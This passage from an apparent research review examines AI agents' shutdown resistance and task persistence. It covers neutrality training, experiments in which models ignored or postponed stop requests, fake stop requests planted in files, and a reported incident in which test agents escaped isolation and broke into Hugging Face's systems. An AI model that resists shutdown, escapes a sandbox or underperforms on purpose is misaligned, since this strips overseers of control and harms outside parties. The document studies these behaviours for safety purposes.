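where u(X, l) is the expected value of X if shutdown comes after l steps, and the sum covers every possible length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent gains nothing by making an early shutdown less likely. Resisting usually takes time or resources, which lowers the agent's score at every length, so it doesn't resist.

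Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such preferences. An agent plays the same small grid game many times without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. Its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the round, a is how often the agent has already chosen a game of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose that there are two lengths and that the agent chose the long game in the first two rounds. In the third, the long game multiplies its reward by 0.9 and the short game by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length it has neglected, the best it can do is choose at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

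Cullen and colleagues scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collected for the game length it chose. Neutrality is highest when an agent chooses each length equally often. On games they hadn't seen, two kinds of trained agent scored about 0.75 on both measures. A language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, but it only had to pick one of five written options. The results show that the training method works in simple games, but not whether an agent with real work to finish would stop.

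Thorstad objects that this neutrality lowers performance. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, a neutral agent plays the short game half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares its result only with the best possible result for each length. Thornley could reply that real agents seldom face such a choice, because almost any option leaves some chance of a shutdown at each moment, and the agent then follows his rule instead of choosing at random.

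But Thornley himself gives an example in which a neutral agent still acts recklessly. The agent can work, which earns $1 and carries a 1 per cent risk of early shutdown, or steal, which earns $2 and carries a 99 per cent risk. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100. Working is therefore worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. That works for mistakes people can undo, but it is much less reassuring when the first reckless act does lasting harm.

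### Unfinished work, unclear instructions or self-preservation?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some 2025 models prevented a shutdown to finish a task. According to the science news site ScienceAlert, the researchers, at Palisade Research, think a drive to complete the assigned task is a more likely cause than a will to survive.

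In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation. The models had been told to solve a set of maths problems and also to allow the shutdown, but the prompt didn't make clear which instruction took priority. The researchers rewrote it to put the stop instruction above everything else and to explain how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. As Thorstad notes, the models also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them, which should have triggered any survival instinct. When the stop instruction came after they had finished the maths, they complied every time, even without the clearer wording.

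The DeepMind researchers concluded that the cause was ambiguity, not a survival drive. Their results are strong evidence against a powerful urge for self-preservation in these three models, though zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. They are weaker evidence against a drive to finish. Putting the stop instruction first removes the ambiguity, but it could also outweigh a remaining drive to finish. Letting the model finish first removes both the ambiguity and any conflict with a drive to finish, so it can't separate the two explanations.

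Critics of the analysis similarly argued that a model might infer that shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal, yet comply because a clear instruction counts for more. They said developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a goal from the prompt is much safer than one the model carries from task to task, because the prompt can also set limits on it. The critics answered that this makes little difference if models infer again with each new goal that avoiding shutdown is useful.

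The reply about prompts is persuasive only if models reliably obey the limits, and Grok 4 did not. According to Thorstad's summary, when Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A clearer instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67 per cent, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced it to 2 per cent. The DeepMind researchers hadn't tested Grok 4, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance came from this one model out of thirteen, and that the experiment used only one kind of task.

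### Stop requests in the middle of programming work

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of work. They took recorded sessions in which agents fixed software bugs (SWE-bench), carried out command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) or helped real developers (SWE-chat). They inserted a stop request at ten points in each session, using six wordings at each point. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. With 50 sessions of each kind and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests.

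The first four columns of figures show the percentage of genuine requests each model ignored. In the fourth, the model could not check the signature. The last column shows how many fake requests, planted in files or query results, made the model stop.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
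| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the disobedience occurs because agents can't verify who sent the stop request. Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of stop requests on Terminal-Bench when it couldn't check them and none when it could. It obeyed only one fake request, while Gemini, which rarely ignored a genuine one, obeyed 26. An agent that ignores some unsigned stop requests may therefore be avoiding fake ones rather than trying to finish its task.

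Some models kept working even after the signature check had confirmed the shutdown request. These cases made up 61 per cent of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. It treated another request, which said the budget was almost used up, as a reason to hurry.

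Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons models gave for disobeying stop requests. Models said they were putting the task first or had nearly finished in 26 per cent of disobedient responses on SWE-bench, 27 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 34 per cent on SWE-chat. Since the average rates of disobedience were 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent, models gave these reasons for disobeying roughly 0.2 to 1 per cent of all stop requests. The true figure may be higher, because about half of the disobedient responses on SWE-bench included no reason. A stated reason may also differ from the real cause.

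Models disobeyed least often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, even though this message never told them to stop. On SWE-chat they disregarded it 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop now. This would make sense if models sometimes carry on because they assume someone still wants the result, but the messages differed in other ways too, so it is only a hint. Models also didn't consistently resist more as the session went on. Disobedience rose towards the end on SWE-bench, peaked in the middle on Terminal-Bench and stayed level on SWE-chat.

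The scoring probably exaggerates resistance by counting postponement as disobedience. The instructions listed postponing as an available action, so a model could reasonably have treated it as allowed. In 18.5 per cent of the disobedient SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the "postpone" action.

In other respects, the test may miss resistance. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and two outside models rated the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as easy to recognise as tests. The test also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The scheme in the reward table that gives no reward for work finished after the instruction would encourage agents to do this.

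To test whether training is responsible, developers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a reward for stopping, and then send both the same requests to stop. Reinforcement learning does not always produce an agent that keeps working until it finishes. OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions.

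### When deployed agents keep going

Outside the laboratory, an agent can keep going after a stop message for reasons unrelated to reward. The message, like a suspended task, may get lost when the software summarises the agent's context. It can also wait unread while a long command runs. Having the software enforce the stop, rather than relying on the model to act on the message, avoids both problems.

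An agent may also stop while something it started keeps running, such as a background program or a second agent working on part of the task. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law deals with stopping dangerous systems, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as stopping when it gave the right reply, which doesn't show that every process would have ended. To stop everything, the user needs a list of what the agent has launched and a way to end all of it.

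The reward calculation concerns an agent that has received the stop instruction and overrides it. To show that this happened, an investigator needs a log showing that the message was in the agent's context when the model issued its next command. A user who sees files still changing after typing "stop" can't tell whether the agent overrode the instruction, the message was lost, or a background program was still running.

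Large collections of incidents don't yet make this distinction. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. This suggests inadequate controls more than defiance, but the categories don't record whether an agent received an instruction to stop and ignored it.

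The most serious case Perez describes happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scoring program worked. That fits the concern that agents trained to score well will cross boundaries to do so, but nobody had sent these agents a stop message, so this wasn't a refusal to stop either. Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

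## How far do the human findings apply to AI agents?

The human findings are a good source of hypotheses about AI agents, but weak evidence of how agents behave. People and agents can both resume an interrupted task, but an agent may do so for reasons that have no human counterpart. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent returns to a task it has begun when it is free not to.

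### The case for carrying them over

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often write about unfinished tasks. In to-do lists and meeting minutes, for example, they return repeatedly to items that are still open. A model that learns to predict such text could also learn to return to unfinished tasks. It could equally learn to abandon them, since people also write about projects they gave up. It is therefore plausible that agents resume interrupted tasks, but we can't tell from this argument how strong the tendency should be.

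Some evidence suggests a resemblance to people inside the models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a programming model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text into the current step) whose output showed which job the model was about to do. A description decoded from these heads usually matched the job before the model had written any code for it. When the researchers transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same job.

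The signal persisted while the model wrote the code and faded towards the end of the job. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare this with Goschke and Kuhl's finding that an intention stays active until a person carries it out. But a language model can't carry an inner state forward over a long stretch of text, so they propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with what it has written and works on whatever is missing. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the instructions, the model switched to a different job. They also report that models of this size did not reliably persist through unexpected obstacles, which are closer to an interruption than anything in their main experiments.

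Agents can also carry on when they have no instructions to reread. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took snapshots of half-finished work in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They prompted models for the next step and let them ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81 per cent of responses in a simulated household, 37 per cent in a science laboratory and 95 per cent in an online shop. In the household, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when the next step was obvious from the history, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but 29 per cent of the time when it still had a choice to make.

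The models were probably just continuing a familiar sequence of actions, although this looks like a pull to finish. The researchers had removed the goal and checked the history for clues to it. Unlike Lewin's theory and the cue model, this explanation doesn't require a goal. An agent that returns to a half-filled spreadsheet might likewise do so only because filling in the next row is the most likely next step.

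### Where the comparison breaks down

Ovsiankina's participants had 15 to 20 seconds with nothing to do. An agent usually has no such moment, because the model isn't running while it waits. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions with coding agents. In the median session, the model or its tools ran for only 20 per cent of the time, and most of the gaps lasted between one and ten minutes. A gap typically ends with a person's approval, a new instruction or a result from another agent, so the agent has something to do as soon as it starts again.

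Developers can give agents free time. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work on its own after its user has been away for more than 30 minutes, but it chooses from built-in routines. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents that could act on their own initiative rarely did so and usually asked their operators for detailed instructions. Technical faults may partly explain this.

A person's goal also fades from memory, while an agent with a full transcript can read the original request word for word a week later. A delay that adds no text should therefore make no difference to the agent. But the text that the second task adds could make the agent less likely to resume the interrupted one.

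Whether an agent returns to an interrupted task may also depend on who set each task, because a developer's system prompt normally outranks a user's message. Models don't apply this ranking consistently. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message immediately after it. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode mostly followed the user.

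In another of their tests, the researchers had models maximise profits for 15 rounds, then edited the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Standard Claude consistently kept maximising profits, but the version that reasons at length before acting switched. The standard version may have missed the edit, since it had readily dropped its original goal when a user message contradicted it, so its persistence shouldn't be taken as a sign of a quasi-need.

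### Why 67, 74 and 49 per cent can't be compared

Most of the human experiments measured whether people resumed a task without being told to, whereas He and colleagues instructed their voice agents to resume. The pooled human resumption rate of 67 per cent is therefore hard to compare with the agents' rates of 74 per cent after a pause and 49 per cent after a question, although the figures look close.

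The scoring also differs, because an agent that started its report over counted as failing, whereas a person who started a puzzle over would presumably have counted as resuming.

Neither set of figures has a baseline, and for agents the baseline could be almost any value. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files contained pending reviews and gaps in the records. Given prompts such as "You have no assigned task", the agents read the records in 97 per cent of runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In 32 per cent they said they needed an instruction. Across nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one piece of pending work in 72 per cent of runs and worked on any of it in 4 per cent.

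These agents hadn't begun the work themselves, so the study resembles Ovsiankina's test with patterns that somebody else had half shaded. The 4 per cent figure is a possible baseline, but the baseline may differ greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the nine, worked on pending items in 87 per cent of runs when the prompt asked it to see what needed doing.

### A pull that ends when the task does

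If agents do share the human tendency to resume interrupted tasks, this could be reassuring. In people, the urge to resume ends when they finish the task, and often when they finish something else that serves the same purpose. An agent like this would have a limited aim and be done once it achieved it, whereas an open-ended maximiser can always get more of what it seeks.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets a reward of 1 for closing a shop's March accounts and nothing for any later work. A second agent, a maximiser, gets 1 for every month it closes, and could close ten more after March. If both are told to stop once they have closed March, the first agent loses no reward, while the maximiser loses the 10 it could still have earned. The maximiser therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped for as long as there is more work to find.

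But the bookkeeping agent also has a reason to resist being stopped while March is still open, because it would lose the reward for finishing. People mostly tell agents to stop while the agents are working, which is when a bounded pull is active. An agent that gets a new task whenever it finishes the last one would nearly always be in this state. Boundedness does limit what the agent can gain by resisting, so it has little reason to take elaborate measures to stay running, especially if they would take longer than the accounts. Boundedness should therefore make resistance briefer and probably milder, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop.

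A bounded task also needs an end that the agent recognises. An agent that tries to be as certain as possible that the accounts are right can keep checking them indefinitely. Agents also sometimes miss a clear end. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) examined 114 cases in which an agent took over a task with a record showing that an address update was complete. In two of them, the new agent repeated the update. This does little harm with an address, but paying a bill twice would matter more.

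### Four untested predictions

The conditions that change human resumption suggest four predictions for agents, none of which seems to have had a direct test.

The first concerns substitute tasks. An agent that breaks off a search for flights to Rome should return to it less often after booking a suitable train than after an equally long but unrelated job. This would also help show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or continuing a pattern, because the next step in the half-finished search is the same whether or not the user still needs a flight. Agents may not notice that the user no longer needs one. The robots in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) could put off bringing someone a bottle until they had located the person, but generally couldn't recognise that a pending task had become unnecessary.

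A written handover plan should make an agent more likely to return to an interrupted task, if it works like the specific plans that helped students finish their holiday projects. The evidence on human resumption is thin. Bechtel and Sroka tested the effect of a work plan in 1966 on 178 students stringing beads. Ghibellini and Meier give only the average resumption rate across conditions, 50 per cent, which doesn't show whether the plan helped. A plan could even make agents less likely to return if they take it to mean that somebody else will do the rest. The plan would also have to separate finished steps from remaining ones. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again from the original request could pay twice.

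Telling an agent that a task is over and nobody needs the result should reduce returns more than giving it a different task does. Some informal evidence comes from the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest in which several agents pursue goals in public. In July 2025 the organisers ended a contest between the agents' merchandise shops and gave them a holiday. According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), the agents spent much of the next two days fixing their shops. But viewers had pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size, and the agents may have taken this reminder as a request.

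The organisers later closed goals more firmly. In December, they let the agents choose any goal except the previous one and asked them to note this in their memory (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). The agents moved on to new projects. The organisers later suggested that the agents record their park-cleaning goal as over, but also invited them to wrap it up (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026). One agent then built a toolkit for organising clean-ups, and another tried to email the volunteers. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell what difference the closing messages made.

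The last prediction is that an agent will return to a task more often if it loses ten points for leaving it unfinished than if it earns ten points for finishing it. A general reluctance to switch could explain the human result, so the test should include a choice that involves no unfinished work, such as whether to keep one tool or swap it for another.

### An experiment on agents left to themselves

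No existing study of AI agents interrupts a task and then gives the agent free time. Kozachek and Srivastava gave agents free time but no task that could be interrupted, while Menon and colleagues changed agents' goals but always left them with one to pursue.

Suppose task A is to enter 40 customer letters into a spreadsheet. After 20 letters, the user gives the agent task B, summarising an unrelated report. When the agent finishes B, the software sends a neutral message saying that the session is still open and no task is assigned, then lets the agent take up to 20 more steps. The letters and the spreadsheet are still in the agent's folder, and the agent counts as returning to task A if it changes the spreadsheet. The experimenter randomly assigns runs to four groups.

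| Group | Work on A before B | Instruction when B begins |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | Enters 20 letters | Do B |
| Never started | None, but a spreadsheet with 20 entries is in the folder | Do B |
| Finished | Enters all 40 letters | Do B |
| Forbidden | Enters 20 letters | Do B, and do not go back to the letters |

If the interrupted group later works on A no more often than the group that never started it, then starting A had no detectable effect. If the group that finished A changes its spreadsheet as often as the interrupted group does, the agents may just be tinkering with recent work.

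If the interrupted group instead returns more often than both, its agents may only be obeying the original request. The forbidden group tests this. If the forbidden agents return more often than those that never started, obedience can't be the reason. If they don't return, obedience is the simplest explanation, though the ban may also have outweighed a weak inclination to return.

The usual instructions for agents would invalidate the test. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break rules, quotes a default prompt that says "Keep working until the task is actually complete." An agent that returned to the letters under this prompt would only be following instructions, so the experimenter must remove such lines. *Unfinished-Bench* also labels automatic messages as not coming from the user. The neutral message needs the same label, or the agent might take it as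 a hint. If an agent asks whether to continue with the letters, the experimenter should record this separately, as Ovsiankina did with mere tendencies to resume.

The task also shouldn't resemble the Berlin experiments. Van Bergen could exclude the three participants who recognised her experiment, but a model that has read about the Zeigarnik effect may not say that it recognises the task.

How many runs would this take? For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is

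n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of runs per group, p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting a real one. For rates of 67 and 50 per cent, p̄ is 0.585 and

n = (1.366 + 0.577)² ÷ 0.17² ≈ 130.6

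The experiment therefore needs about 131 independent runs per group, or 524 in all. If the experimenter makes three comparisons and divides the 5 per cent risk of a false positive equally among them, the number rises to about 175 per group.

The 67 and 50 per cent are placeholders: the first is the pooled human rate, and the second is what Ghibellini and Meier call chance. If the rates were 21 and 4 per cent, also 17 points apart, 59 runs per group would be enough. If the gap were half as large, at 58.5 against 50 per cent, each group would need about 540 runs.

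The runs must also be independent. Running one model 131 times on the same letters is more like testing one person 131 times than 131 people, because a single model can behave very similarly each time. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, for example, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each followed one broad pattern in all three of their runs.

Using many different tasks helps, but runs of the same task will still resemble one another. If each group has its own tasks, with ten runs of each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.2, the number of runs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 367 per group. Giving every group the same tasks avoids much of this increase, because a tempting task then raises the return rate in every group. The experimenter should also test several models and report each separately. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the share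 of runs in which an agent produced anything unprompted ranged from 0 per cent for one model to 90 per cent for another.
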